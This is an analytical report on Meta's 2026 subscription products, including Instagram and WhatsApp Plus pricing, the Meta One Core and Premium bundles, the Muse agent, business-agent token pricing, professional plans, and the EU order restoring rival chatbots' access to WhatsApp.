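Meta began testing Instagram Plus on 30 March 2026, according to Philstar Tech (2026), and offered it only to selected users. heise online's *Meta tests "Instagram Plus" with new premium features* reports that Meta confirmed the test without naming the countries. According to social media posts, the test ran in Mexico, Japan and the Philippines, but it may have included other countries. The first month was free in the Philippines, according to Medilo's *Instagram Plus launches in the Philippines at ₱65/month* (2026). The WhatsApp test followed in April.

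The Instagram prices below and their dollar equivalents come from BGR's *Instagram Finally Found A Premium Feature You Might Want*, and the WhatsApp prices come from Raval.

| Subscription | Place | Early price a month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instagram Plus | Mexico | 39 Mexican pesos ($2.20) |
| Instagram Plus | Japan | 319 yen ($2) |
| Instagram Plus | Philippines | 65 Philippine pesos ($1.07) |
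| WhatsApp Plus | Europe | 2.49 euros |
| WhatsApp Plus | Mexico | 29 Mexican pesos |
| WhatsApp Plus | Pakistan | 229 Pakistani rupees |

In Mexico, WhatsApp Plus cost about three quarters as much as Instagram Plus, and Meta later kept nearly the same ratio in the United States. Prices are lower in some other countries. Instagram Plus still costs 319 yen in Japan, about half the US price, according to Kata. In Malaysia, RinggitPlus found app subscriptions starting at 3.50 ringgit a month, less than a dollar. Multiplying the worldwide number of subscribers by $3.99 would therefore overstate what they pay.

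Reports date the launch of Instagram Plus to March, May or June. Meta announced all three app subscriptions on 27 May, but 9to5Mac's *Instagram Plus launches on iPhone, here’s every new feature* called that launch confusing because the news came through another outlet and a hard-to-find video. Instagram published its own announcement on 4 June, the date of CBS News' *Meta is selling $3.99 monthly subscriptions for Instagram Plus*, and said the worldwide rollout was "starting today". Both May and June are defensible, depending on whether the launch means the announcement or Instagram's own rollout. March, the month given in Instapulse's *Instagram Plus 2026*, for example, is wrong because Meta had only begun the limited test then.

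### Why these features cost Meta so little

During the March test, Gadget Review's *Instagram May Start Charging for Something Users Always Had* argued that the features "cost virtually nothing to implement". That leaves out the engineers who build and maintain them, but each use does cost Meta almost nothing. A custom icon is a small picture that Meta can include in the app. Instagram already records who opens a story for the free viewer list, so counting replays takes little extra work. Keeping a story up for a second day means storing a short file for longer and sending it to a few more viewers.

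Previewing stories all day therefore adds hardly anything to what a subscriber costs Meta, unlike making AI videos all day. For each additional subscriber who pays through an app, Meta's largest cost is probably Apple's or Google's commission.

Meta lists no monthly allowance for app icons and story previews, but it sets one for AI use, which *Meta Adds Paid Subscription Tiers Across Facebook, Instagram, and WhatsApp* (Jungco, 2026) likens to cloud capacity.

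Subscribers can use Story Spotlight only once a week, but computing costs are unlikely to be the reason. Only one story can come first in a tray, and Social Media Today pointed out that Instagram cannot give every subscriber the best position if many people buy the feature. If someone follows 200 people who post stories and 4 of them use Spotlight every week, a spotlighted story arrives about every two days. If 100 of them use it, about 14 stories a day compete for the front of the tray. Spotlight is therefore worth most to subscribers when few other people have it.

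### Selling the ability to watch unseen

The most serious objection is that Story Preview may make stalking easier. BGR raised this concern in April, before the subscriptions launched, but also noted that the feature gives viewers more privacy. Story Preview drew attention as soon as the subscriptions launched, according to Inquirer Technology's *Meta is now charging users to anonymously view Stories* (2026).

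Meta presents watching stories unseen as a way to "preview stories without the pressure to react". This helps a viewer who doesn't want a friend to expect a reply, but not the person who posted the story, who gets no notification and cannot tell which followers subscribe. A private account keeps out strangers, but an approved follower with a subscription can still watch unseen.

Instagram also promised that the free app "isn't changing". People who don't pay keep the same features, but the story viewer list has become less reliable. Before Story Preview, it showed which accounts had opened a story, and now any number of subscribers may be missing from it. According to Kata, businesses may therefore underestimate interest in their stories. In this sense, Meta is selling subscribers an advantage that puts other users at a disadvantage, which a new font or icon does not.

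People could already watch a public account's stories under a false name by opening a second account, so the harm is easy to overstate. Story Preview makes this easier and gives it Meta's approval. Meta could have made hidden viewing reciprocal, as it did with read receipts on WhatsApp. Anyone can turn those off for free, but they then can't see other people's receipts in private chats. Instagram Plus instead lets subscribers watch others in secret and get more information about their own viewers.

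Those two benefits also work against each other. A subscriber who searches a viewer list for a former partner and does not find them cannot tell whether that person did not watch or paid to stay hidden, so viewer search becomes less useful as more people subscribe.

Other critics worry about the effect on subscribers themselves. La Vie Zine quotes a Reddit user who described keeping tabs on "crushes or enemies" as a form of self-torture, and a TikTok user who tried Instagram Plus and said the rewatch count made replays seem more meaningful than they were. Someone may replay a story because they swiped past it too quickly. These few reactions don't show how common the problem is, but alerts about chosen viewers and the times of their visits would make it easier to check on someone compulsively. Meta's published case for the insights, that they offer more control and a clearer picture of who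 is watching, doesn't address this worry.

Another complaint is that the subscriptions offer too little. Social Media Today considered many of the Instagram features minor and most of the rest useful to only a few people.

### Do people pay for features like these?

Snapchat+, a subscription to the messaging app Snapchat, is the closest precedent. It also costs $3.99 a month in the United States and also sells custom icons and a story rewatch count. BGR reports that Snapchat had 25 million subscribers in early 2026 and about $1 billion in annual revenue from subscriptions and other in-app purchases combined. At the full US price, 25 million subscribers would pay $1.2 billion a year, so the average subscriber must pay less than $3.99 a month, probably because prices are lower in many countries.

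X Premium, the social network X's subscription, offers a verification mark, fewer adverts, longer posts and more visible replies, according to The Keyword, so it is partly a tool for people who want an audience. Social Media Today estimates that fewer than 1% of X's users pay for it, compared with about 2.6% of Snapchat's users who pay for Snapchat's subscription. Even YouTube Premium, which removes adverts from videos, reaches only about 4.5% of YouTube's users.

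Millions of people pay for the small social features in Snapchat+, although nearly all of Snapchat's users do without them. Social Media Today expected Instagram Plus to interest around 2% of Instagram's users and doubted that Meta would try to make it much more attractive. If subscribers got a much better app, non-subscribers would have a noticeably worse one, and Meta depends on them to see its adverts.

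## How did the test become a worldwide bundle, and where does the Muse agent fit?

Meta began selling Meta One worldwide on 15 September 2026, less than four months after announcing a test in three countries. By then it had renamed the $7.99 consumer plan Meta One Core, but the price was the same and the contents were nearly the same. A week before the worldwide launch, Meta had released the Muse agent, which carries out tasks for its user, but did not include it in the Meta One plans.

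### From Meta One Plus to Meta One Core

The name changed between early July and late August. Meta's help page on AI usage, updated around 8 July, still called the plan Meta One Plus. On 26 August, *Meta adds new AI subscription packages* (Hutchinson, 2026) described two plans, Meta AI Core and Meta AI Premium, based on screenshots that the app researcher Radu Oncescu had posted on Threads.

Core was almost certainly Meta One Plus under another name, although Hutchinson treated it as a new plan for people who wanted more than the free chatbot but less than Premium. Both cost $7.99 and were one step below Premium, and Meta's current list of plans has no Meta One Plus. Hutchinson also mistakenly called the three app subscriptions verification packages. Meta sells its verified badge through Meta Verified and the plans for creators and businesses.

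The bundle existed before the name Core. In early July, UploadVR's *Subscription Now Required For Longer Access To Some Meta Glasses Features* quoted Meta's description of Meta One Plus, which already included all three app subscriptions "at a discounted price compared to subscribing separately". Meta now uses the same words for Core. It dropped only one benefit from the description, more use of Thinking mode.

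UploadVR also wrote that Meta One had started rolling out "last month in select regions", which supports June as the month when people could first pay for the AI plans. Both plans still had limited availability at the end of the summer, according to EMARKETER.

Meta has not explained the new name, but the change removes the confusion between Meta One Plus and Instagram Plus, because "Plus" now always means a subscription for a single app.

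### What the bundle saves

The three app subscriptions cost $10.97 a month in the United States when bought separately ($3.99 + $3.99 + $2.99). Core costs $7.99, so it saves $2.98, or 27%, before counting the extra AI use. In May, Siegler suggested that Meta could bundle the three apps for $9.99, "about a buck off". Meta's price was $2 lower and included the extra AI use.

Few people will want all three, though, and the saving depends on which ones they would have bought.

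| Apps a person wants to pay for | Price bought separately | Core at $7.99 costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| WhatsApp | $2.99 | $5.00 more |
| Instagram | $3.99 | $4.00 more |
| Instagram and WhatsApp | $6.98 | $1.01 more |
| Instagram and Facebook | $7.98 | $0.01 more |
| Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp | $10.97 | $2.98 less |

Core costs one cent more than Instagram Plus and Facebook Plus together, and it adds WhatsApp Plus and the AI allowance. For someone who only wants Instagram Plus, Core is worth buying only if everything else in it is worth at least $4 a month to them.

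Meta can gain from this discount because people value the parts differently. Suppose someone would pay up to $5 a month for Instagram Plus, $2 each for the Facebook and WhatsApp features, and $1 for more AI use. If Meta sold everything separately, this person would buy only Instagram Plus, and Meta would get $3.99. Core is worth $10 to them, so they buy it and Meta gets $7.99. The additional app features cost Meta almost nothing to supply. The discount loses Meta money only on people who would otherwise have bought all three subscriptions, and there are probably few of them.

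The bundle also makes extra AI use easier to sell. During the test, BGR's *Here's What You Actually Get For Your Money* concluded that most people could do without the AI plans but the app subscriptions "can actually be worth it". EMARKETER also questioned whether Meta could persuade people that Meta AI was worth paying for. Meta doesn't have to do that with Core, because people can buy the plan for its app features and never use the AI allowance. The number of Core subscribers is therefore a poor measure of demand for Meta AI.

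The price difference between Core and Premium is a better guide to what Meta charges for AI, because both plans include the same app subscriptions and the extra $12 a month pays only for a larger AI allowance. At Meta's developer price, $12 would buy 1,200 images, so the upgrade is worthwhile only for people who want a lot of images or videos.

### The launch on 15 September

Reuters' *Meta launches subscriptions with enhanced AI features* (2026) reports that Meta One offered more than 50 features across Meta's apps and had already reached 15 million subscriptions and trials. Prices ranged from $2.99 to $499 a month, with the highest prices for businesses and creators (Bell, 2026, *Meta adds new subscription tiers for businesses, creators and 'AI power users'*). Consumers in the United States could choose from Core, Premium and the three app subscriptions, at the prices Meta had announced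 in May.

Meta had since added features to the app subscriptions. *‘Meta One’ Subscriptions Launched for Instagram, Facebook, and WhatsApp* (Qureshi, 2026) lists scheduled backups in WhatsApp Plus, and "super reactions" to posts and more statistics about reels (short public videos) in Facebook Plus. *Meta introduces ‘Meta One’ unified subscription model across apps* (The New Indian Express, 2026) mentions audio effects as well as photo restyling among the AI tools that Core and Premium cover.

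Meta said the core functions of its apps and basic use of Meta AI would stay free, according to Reuters. "Basic" is vague, and a free user may consider a few pictures a day basic but still reach a limit.

Two days after the launch, *Social media users hit back at Instagram's Adam Mosseri* (Combs, 2026) described a "damning reaction" to a post in which Mosseri, the head of Instagram, promoted Meta One. The replies are poor evidence of how the plans would sell, since people who are content with a subscription, or indifferent to it, have little reason to reply.

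### Prices in India

Meta's prices vary by country. The New Indian Express gives Indian prices, and the last column of this table shows each one divided by the US price.

| Plan | United States | India | Rupees charged per dollar of the US price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cheapest app subscription | $2.99 | ₹79 | 26 |
| Meta One Core | $7.99 | ₹549 | 69 |
| Meta One Premium | $19.99 | ₹1,950 | 98 |

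The last column shows that Meta's price reduction for India is largest for the cheapest app subscription and smallest for Premium. Costs would explain this pattern well. A custom icon costs Meta almost nothing wherever the subscriber lives, so Meta gains from any price above the app store's commission. Generating a video takes as much computing for someone in Mumbai as for someone in Chicago, which limits how far Meta can reduce the price of a plan for people who make many videos. Meta has not said how it sets its prices, and Premium's likely buyers in India may also be richer than the people who buy a ₹79 subscription.

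The bundle may not save Indian subscribers anything. In the United States, the Facebook and Instagram subscriptions each cost a third more than WhatsApp Plus. At the same ratio in India, all three would cost about ₹290 a month, just over half the price of Core. Core would be cheaper only if the other two subscriptions averaged more than ₹235, about three times the ₹79 price of the cheapest. Meta generally describes Core as cheaper than buying the subscriptions separately, so either two of the Indian subscriptions cost much more than ₹79 or the discount does not apply in India.

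### Where people can buy it in December

The launch can fairly be called worldwide, although nobody seems to have published a list of countries. J-CAST ニュース reported that Meta One was available around the world, with plans and prices that varied by region, app and account type. Qureshi wrote that it was rolling out globally "across all supported markets", a phrase that doesn't specify which markets are supported.

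In late November, Meta's help page on the plans still opened with a notice from the summer that Meta One was "in limited testing", but further down it described Meta One as "becoming available globally". The second statement fits the September launch, and Meta probably forgot to remove the first. Even so, some people will not find the plans in their apps, and Meta tells them that the option "may not be available to you yet".

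The pages also differ on where people can sign up. The overview says Meta is still working on web sign-up, while the pages for Core and Premium already list the web alongside iPhone and Android. A phone is the safer choice, since Meta bills both plans through the phone's app store. Neither plan is open to business accounts, which include Facebook Pages and Instagram's professional business accounts. Someone who runs a shop from such an account would need either a personal account to buy Core or one of the business plans.

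There is no sign that Meta has changed its US consumer prices since September. But its help pages do not list prices, so a small increase would probably appear first in the apps.

Meta also said at the launch that Meta One would soon expand to Edits, its video-editing app, and to its AI glasses. By late November, Meta listed cloud storage for Edits projects as a benefit, but only in the plans for creators and businesses, and it still listed no benefits for the glasses.

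### What the Muse agent does

Meta launched the Muse agent in the United States on 8 September. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes it as a personal AI agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". The word "proactively" suggests that it sometimes starts tasks without being asked, which a chatbot does not do. Muse also took the place of Manus in Meta's plans.

Meta's *Meet Muse* (2026) gives examples of what the agent can do, including booking a ski weekend in the French Alps, finding clothes that appeared in a user's saved reels, and sourcing handmade Christmas gifts in Berlin. The clothing search depends on Instagram data that other companies' agents would not normally have.

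Work like this uses far more computing than a conversation. To book the ski weekend, an agent has to look up dates, compare trains and hotels, check the total against a budget and fill in forms. After each step, the model usually rereads the whole record of the task before choosing the next one. If every step adds 5,000 tokens, the model reads 5,000 tokens at the first step, 10,000 at the second and 100,000 at the twentieth. Over 20 steps that adds up to 1.05 million tokens, although the final record is only 100,000 tokens long. Developers reduce the computing needed by storing the results of earlier reading, but a long task still uses a lot.

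### Free use and paid plans

Most people can use the agent without paying. The free allowance of 100 million tokens a week would cover about 95 tasks like the ski weekend, assuming that Meta counts every token the model reads. Such tasks use far more tokens than a chatbot answer, which might be 200 tokens long.

Even so, the weekly allowance is generous. At Meta's developer price for text from Muse Spark, it would be worth $425, and the 6% that Gizmodo's writer used would be worth $25.50, more than a month of Premium. These are upper limits, because an agent reads much more than it writes, AI companies normally charge less for reading, and Meta's costs may be well below its prices. But if the true cost were a tenth as high, a free user who used the whole allowance would still cost Meta over $40 a week.

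Heavier use of the agent reportedly costs $20 or $100 a month, but neither price is confirmed. It is clearer that Meta sells subscriptions for the agent, because it promised those subscribers early access to Muse Wonder, a benefit that Core and Premium do not offer.

None of the Meta One plans includes the Muse agent. It does not appear in Meta's list of benefits for the two consumer plans and the four plans for creators and businesses. J-CAST ニュース reported that Core and Premium raise the usage limits for "Muse", and Qureshi also mentioned Muse in connection with Core, but both meant the Muse models that make images and videos, not the agent. The business agent in some of the more expensive plans is also different, because it answers a company's customers.

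Someone who wants both Premium's picture allowance and a paid version of the agent therefore needs two subscriptions, which would cost about $40 a month in total at the agent's reported price of $20.

### Ten million accounts

More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts within a month and a half of its launch, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). That averages about 230,000 new accounts a day through 21 October. This is a fast start for a new product, but the total is less than 3% of the two countries' population, and Meta can advertise the agent to nearly everyone there for free.

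The number of accounts also doesn't measure how often people use the agent or how many of them pay. Because the free allowance is so large, the share who pay could be very small.

The agent reached the European Union on 7 December, three months after the US launch.

### Could the agent earn more per user than Meta's apps?

Zuckerberg reportedly expects the agent to earn more per user than Meta's apps do. This remark is also unconfirmed, but comparing it with Meta's advertising income shows how ambitious that expectation would be.

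Adverts bring in $5.50 a month per daily user worldwide. If the agent's only income were a $20-a-month subscription, 28% of its users would have to pay to match that. In the United States, where an average user brings in at least $200 a year, 83% would have to pay. Both shares are far above the few per cent of Snapchat or YouTube users who pay for a subscription.

A more expensive plan helps, but not enough. If 5% of users paid $20 a month and another 1% paid $100, the average across all users would be $2 a month. So if Zuckerberg is right, most of the money will probably have to come from something other than subscriptions. For example, Meta could earn a commission on each purchase made through an agent that books hotels and finds clothes, and the commission on one ski holiday might exceed a month's subscription, though this is speculation about Meta's plans. The arithmetic also leaves out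 costs, and the agent costs much more to run than a feed of posts and adverts.

### Why sell the two separately?

Meta has not publicly said why it keeps the agent out of Meta One. In May, Gleit said that Meta One would eventually bring the company's subscriptions together, which suggests that the agent belongs in it. But The Next Web reported that Ma planned to sell agents "alongside" the other subscriptions, which fits what Meta did in September.

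Geography is one plausible reason Premium did not include the Muse agent. Meta sold Core and Premium worldwide from September, but the agent was at first available only in North America. If Premium had included it, most subscribers would have paid for a plan without being able to use its main attraction, or Meta would have needed different versions for different countries.

Cost may matter more in the long run. At the developer price, a month's Core fee would buy less than 2 million tokens of Muse Spark's output, so Meta could not add much agent use to Core without raising its price. Premium's higher fee could cover more, and Meta could cap agent use there as it caps images and videos. Keeping the agent separate avoids that problem and lets Meta learn what people will pay for an agent alone, which it cannot learn from a bundle that also includes features such as animated stickers.

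For now, Meta One is the less ambitious of Meta's two paid AI products. Premium subscribers pay $19.99 a month for pictures, videos and app features, but must buy the agent, which could do chores for them, separately. Meta can easily change this. The agent's arrival in the European Union has already weakened geography as an explanation for the separation. If Meta still sells the two separately once they are available in the same countries, cost will be the more likely reason.

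## What does Meta charge businesses and creators for?

Meta sells businesses an AI agent that answers customers in chats. It also sells four Meta One plans to businesses and creators who want more AI use, publicity and support. Small firms that outgrow the agent's free version buy a Meta One plan to use it more, while larger companies pay for the agent by the token.

### What the business agent does

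Meta announced a wide release of the agent on 3 June 2026 in London at Conversations, its event for business customers. Meta (2026) said more than a million businesses were already using it on WhatsApp and Messenger. The company opened it to firms of all sizes and extended it to Instagram. In a chat, the agent can answer questions about the business, recommend products from its catalogue, book appointments, identify likely buyers, and close a sale. Meta also began offering a few firms a morning briefing on chats missed overnight. Zuckerberg said at the event that the agent would "eventually help you run your whole business", according to Quartz (2026).

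The agent comes in two versions. Small firms use it in the WhatsApp Business app on a phone, without writing code. Larger firms use it on the WhatsApp Business Platform, which connects WhatsApp to a company's own software. The agent can also act in other systems there, for example by looking up an order in the online shop software Shopify.

To set up the agent, the business owner opens the Tools menu in the app, selects the agent and confirms. The agent then learns from the firm's past chats, Facebook Page and website, according to Meta's *Grow your business with an AI agent that responds like you*. The owner can add a catalogue, a price list and instructions about tone, then pose as a customer and correct the replies before switching the agent on. It can reply to everyone, only to new customers, or only to people who come from an advert.

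Suppose someone writes to a guitar shop at midnight to ask about left-handed guitars. The agent could find two in the catalogue, give their prices and suggest a case. If the customer asks for a discount and the owner has told the agent to avoid that topic, it leaves the question for the owner to answer in the morning. The owner can step in at any point, and the agent learns from how they handle the chat.

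On the platform, the agent automatically hands the conversation to a person after low confidence in an answer, a breach of Meta's rules, or a customer's request for a person, according to the *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users* from 360dialog, a firm that connects businesses to WhatsApp. A business can change the message customers see at that moment but cannot turn the handover off.

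Meta's descriptions differ on how much selling the agent does. In its June announcement, Meta said the agent could close sales, but in its guide for small firms, Meta describes the agent passing the customer to a person "when it is time to complete the purchase". Meta also advises owners in the guide to leave common questions to the agent and handle valuable conversations themselves.

Meta (2026) bars finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services from using the agent on the platform. A business must also be in a country that Meta has authorised. 360dialog notes that Meta publishes no list of these countries, so a company has to check whether its own phone number qualifies. Meta said in June that it was expanding the agent "globally", but it still describes the app version as available only in "select markets".

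### Two dollars per million tokens

On the platform, the agent costs $2 per million tokens worldwide. According to Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026), a message typically uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens, so it costs 4 or 5 cents. The price includes delivery on WhatsApp.

A 50-word reply is fewer than 100 tokens. The other tokens Meta bills for must be hidden reasoning or text that the model reads first, such as the business's information and the conversation so far. A company therefore can't estimate its bill from the length of the replies its customers see. Meta doesn't charge for "cache" tokens, which are text the model has already processed and stored. In Meta's examples, a four-reply chat about opening hours costs 16 to 20 cents, and a ten-reply chat that guides a customer through assembling a product costs 40 to 50 cents.

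The platform was free for only a month, from its launch on 1 July until Meta began charging on 1 August (Meta, 2026). At first companies could pay only through a credit line with Meta, which not every business can get. Meta began accepting cards on 8 September. Meta doesn't deliver the agent's messages to the public unless the company has a payment method, so for more than five weeks a firm without a credit line could not use the agent with its customers.

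The app version still has a free allowance. According to 360dialog, a firm that uses it up can wait for it to refresh or buy a Meta One plan.

### WhatsApp now charges for ordinary replies too

Companies on the platform were already paying Meta to message customers before the agent existed. Meta sorts these messages into categories and charges the company for each one it delivers, at rates that depend on the customer's country, while customers pay Meta nothing. Marketing messages promote something, utility messages include order confirmations, and authentication messages carry login codes. A company can start a conversation with any of these, using a prepared template. It can send ordinary replies, which Meta calls service messages, only within 24 hours of the customer's last message.

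Service messages had been free since November 2024. In June 2026 Meta still told businesses that it did not charge for them because helping customers was "always a priority". On 1 October it started charging for service messages beyond the first 1,000 a month from each phone number. The charge applies whether an employee or another company's AI writes the reply. On the same day Meta also started charging for utility messages sent in response to customers, which had been free.

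In one of Meta's examples, a shop reminds a customer about an abandoned basket, the agent answers two questions, an employee helps with an expired card, and the shop confirms the order. In July, Meta would have charged only for the reminder. In August, it would have charged for three messages, because the agent was no longer free. Since October, it has charged for all five, unless the employee's reply falls within the 1,000 free ones.

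When a customer opens a WhatsApp chat through an advert and the business replies, Meta waives its delivery charges for the business's messages for a limited period. The business's staff can answer free during that period, but the agent still costs 4 to 5 cents a message.

The new charge also makes Meta's agent more competitive. Until October, a firm that used another company's AI on WhatsApp paid nothing to deliver the AI's replies. Now it may pay both the AI company and Meta, while a firm that uses Meta's agent pays a single charge. Meta's stated reason is that its pricing should reflect "the value these messages deliver to businesses".

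### A small shop's monthly bill

In one month, a hypothetical clothes shop in Brazil uses the platform's agent to handle 300 simple chats with four replies each and 50 long chats with ten replies each. The simple chats use 24 million tokens (1,200 replies at 20,000 each) and cost $48. The long chats use 12.5 million tokens (500 replies at 25,000 each) and cost $25. The shop pays $73 in total for the agent.

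The shop's staff also send 300 replies, which fall within the free 1,000. The shop's 400 order confirmations add $2.72, since Meta charges 0.68 cents for each one in Brazil, the same as for a service message.

The table compares this with other ways of writing the same 1,700 replies. It uses Meta's estimates that other companies charge 2 cents a message for a simple AI model and 9 cents for a more capable one. Without Meta's agent, all 2,000 replies are service messages, so the shop pays for 1,000 of them.

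| Who writes the 1,700 replies | AI | Delivery of replies | Order confirmations | Monthly total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff | $0 | $6.80 | $2.72 | $9.52 |
| Another company's simple AI | $34.00 | $6.80 | $2.72 | $43.52 |
| Meta's business agent | $73.00 | Included | $2.72 | $75.72 |
| Another company's more capable AI | $153.00 | $6.80 | $2.72 | $162.52 |

These totals leave out wages, marketing messages and any fee to a firm such as 360dialog. The agent costs the shop about $66 a month more than having staff type everything. If an employee would spend three minutes on each of the 350 chats, the agent saves 17.5 hours. It is then worth buying if an hour of staff time costs more than about $3.80. The agent may also win sales at night that the shop would otherwise miss, or lose sales by annoying customers. The shop would have to test this itself.

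A simple AI from another company costs less than Meta's agent and may be good enough for questions about opening hours. Meta's published comparison for 1,000 messages in Brazil put the simple AI at about $27, Meta's agent at $40–50 and a more capable rival AI at about $97. Meta added a delivery charge to the rivals' totals, although a shop's first 1,000 service messages each month are now free. Without that charge, the rivals' totals fall to about $20 and $90. Meta's main pricing page compares its agent only with the more capable AI.

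Meta charges the same price worldwide, so an AI agent's reply costs a shop in India as much as it costs a shop in Germany, although an hour of an employee's time is usually far cheaper in India. Businesses therefore have the least reason to replace employees' typed replies in some of the countries where they use WhatsApp most.

### How many businesses use it

Meta's latest figure for the agent, from June, is more than a million businesses. Most of them are probably small, and Meta has not said how many pay. Quartz puts the number of small business users on WhatsApp at over 200 million, so even if every business using the agent was among them, about one in 200 had adopted it. The agent has plenty of room to grow, since people and businesses have more than a billion active conversations a day across WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram.

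Quartz reports that WhatsApp's paid messaging had reached an annual rate of $2 billion by December 2025. At about $500 million a quarter, it would have been the largest part of Meta's other revenue at the time. The figure predates the agent's token charge and the October charge for replies, so the current rate is probably higher.

If a million businesses each spent $73 a month on the agent, as the Brazilian shop does, Meta would collect $876 million a year. Actual revenue must be much smaller for now, because many firms use the app version and stay within its free allowance.

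### The four professional plans

In May, Meta began testing two plans, Essential ($14.99 a month) and Advanced ($49.99). By September, it had added Expert and Max. Bell reported a top price of $499, which is almost certainly for Max.

Essential provides a verified badge, monitoring for impersonators, the three app subscriptions, a page of links for an Instagram profile, and more AI use. It costs the same as Meta Verified did in the phone apps at launch. Meta Verified included human support, but Meta doesn't list it among Essential's benefits. In the new plans, human support starts with Advanced, where a subscriber paying $49.99 gets one chat with a human agent a month.

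Each plan includes the benefits of the one below it. The table shows the ones that Meta counts.

| Benefit | Essential | Advanced | Expert | Max |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chats with Meta's support staff | None listed | 1 a month | 5 a month | Unlimited |
| Other people who can use the Instagram account | None listed | 4 | 8 | 30 |
| Instagram posts with clickable links | None listed | 4 a month | 8 a month | 12 a month |
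| Facebook reels with clickable links | None listed | 8 a month | 20 a month | Unlimited |
| Credits for WhatsApp broadcasts | None listed | 500 | 1,250 | 5,000 |
| Requests for credit on copied Instagram reels | None listed | 2 a month | 4 a month | 6 a month |
| Storage for Edits video projects | 3 TB | 6 TB | 15 TB | 30 TB |

Advanced also adds scheduled posts and statistics that compare a profile with similar ones. Expert adds custom chat themes and the option of a phone call from support, and Max adds a call with a content strategy adviser every six months. If Max costs $499, it is ten times the price of Advanced. It includes ten times as many broadcast credits and unlimited support chats and links in Facebook reels, but the other benefits in the table increase by less than the price. Max therefore mainly suits a company with a large team, frequent problems that need Meta's staff, or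 many reels that link to its website.

The extra AI use gives creators more images and videos, and businesses more replies from the business agent. Meta lists Expert's extra replies under Messenger and those of the other three plans under WhatsApp Business. This may be a mistake, because Expert is supposed to include everything in Advanced.

Meta doesn't publish how many replies these plans allow. At the platform's price of 4 to 5 cents a reply, $14.99 would buy about 300 to 375 replies, and $49.99 about 1,000 to 1,250. An owner who wants a plan mainly for the agent can count the replies the agent sends in a month on Essential before the allowance runs out, and compare the total with these numbers.

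### Paying for a better place in search

Starting with the Advanced plan, Meta also sells greater visibility. In May, Tolomia reported that Advanced included a higher ranking in Facebook and Instagram search. Meta now describes the search benefit more vaguely, as making it "easier for people to find your profile". Subscribers also get "the opportunity to be featured in Feed" on Facebook, though Meta doesn't promise that they will be. Facebook automatically invites people who react to a subscriber's posts to follow that subscriber.

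This disadvantages everyone who doesn't pay, because moving some businesses up the search results moves others down. Suppose a search for flowers in a town lists ten florists, and the bottom three subscribe to Advanced. If they move to the top, the other seven each drop three places, even though their shops are no worse than before. Those seven can subscribe too, but if all ten do, the order returns to what it was and together they pay Meta about $500 a month. People searching for a florist also lose out if a worse shop appears first because it paid.

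Meta doesn't address this objection in its description of the plans. Businesses could already buy attention on Facebook and Instagram through adverts, but Meta labels adverts, and it mentions no label for a profile that appears higher in search because its owner subscribes. The verified badge doesn't identify these profiles, since Essential subscribers can have one without the search benefit.

Meta sells the search boost only with the plan that costs $35 a month more than Essential, which suggests that the purpose is to earn money from businesses that want to be seen. Meta might also argue that the boost helps people searching, because verified businesses are less likely to be frauds, but if that were the purpose, Essential subscribers would get the same boost.

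How much harm this does depends on the size of the boost, which Meta has not disclosed. A small boost might only affect which of two equally relevant profiles ranks higher. Meta says the paid benefits are not for governments, political organisations or politicians, so a candidate should not be able to use a Meta One plan to rank above an opponent in search.

### The dispute over rival chatbots on WhatsApp

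Meta also decides which other AI companies can reach people through WhatsApp. ChatGPT, Perplexity and smaller assistants such as Luzia and Poke used to be available there, through the same platform that businesses use. On 15 October 2025 Meta announced that it would ban other companies' general-purpose assistants, and the ban took effect on 15 January 2026. Meta AI stayed on WhatsApp, and a shop can still use another company's AI to answer its own customers.

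The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened an investigation in December 2025. Italy's competition authority also imposed temporary measures, which Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures in its Abuse of Dominance* discusses. In March, Meta let rival assistants back into WhatsApp across the EU for a fee. In May, it offered them one month of free access, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

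Neither offer satisfied the Commission. On 9 June it ordered Meta to restore the terms that applied before the ban, including free access, within five working days. Its preliminary findings are that WhatsApp has a dominant position in consumer messaging in Europe and that Meta was abusing it (European Commission, *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, whichever comes first. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of a year's turnover and add daily penalties.

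The Commission's competition chief, Ribera (2026), objected in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures* that the fee was so high that it was "not economically sustainable for competitors" and therefore worked as a ban. She gave no figures, but a fee for every message is a burden for a company offering a free chatbot. Meta charges AI companies separate rates, but even at the 0.68 cents that a shop in Brazil pays, the chatbot's owner would pay about $2 a month for a person who received 300 replies, before computing costs. Meta pays no such fee to an outside company for Meta AI.

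Meta complained that the EU order meant OpenAI and some of the world's largest companies could now use a paid product for free, and called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). It had also argued that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified keeping them out. The Commission rejected both arguments, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

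The complaint about free use was weak in June but is stronger now. A chatbot on WhatsApp mostly sends replies, and in June Meta didn't charge ordinary businesses for replies. It did charge European companies for other kinds of messages, such as marketing. Since October, a European shop has had to pay for replies beyond the first 1,000 a month, while OpenAI could send any number to people in the EU for free. But Meta created that difference itself by introducing the charge almost four months after the order.

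As of mid-October, Meta allows rival AI providers on its WhatsApp Business Platform outside the EU only where the law requires it, according to its *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026).

| Where the WhatsApp user is | Are rival chatbots allowed? | Does Meta charge them for replies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway | Yes | No, since 13 May 2026 |
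| Brazil | Yes | Yes, since 11 March 2026 |
| Türkiye | Yes, since 15 October 2026 | No |
| Other countries | No | Does not apply |

The rule helps Meta sell AI subscriptions because people use Meta AI most in WhatsApp. In the United States and India, Meta's is the only general chatbot available inside WhatsApp, and users who reach its free limit can upgrade to a Meta One plan. They can still open ChatGPT in its own app, so Meta's advantage is convenience, which matters a lot to people who spend much of the day in WhatsApp.

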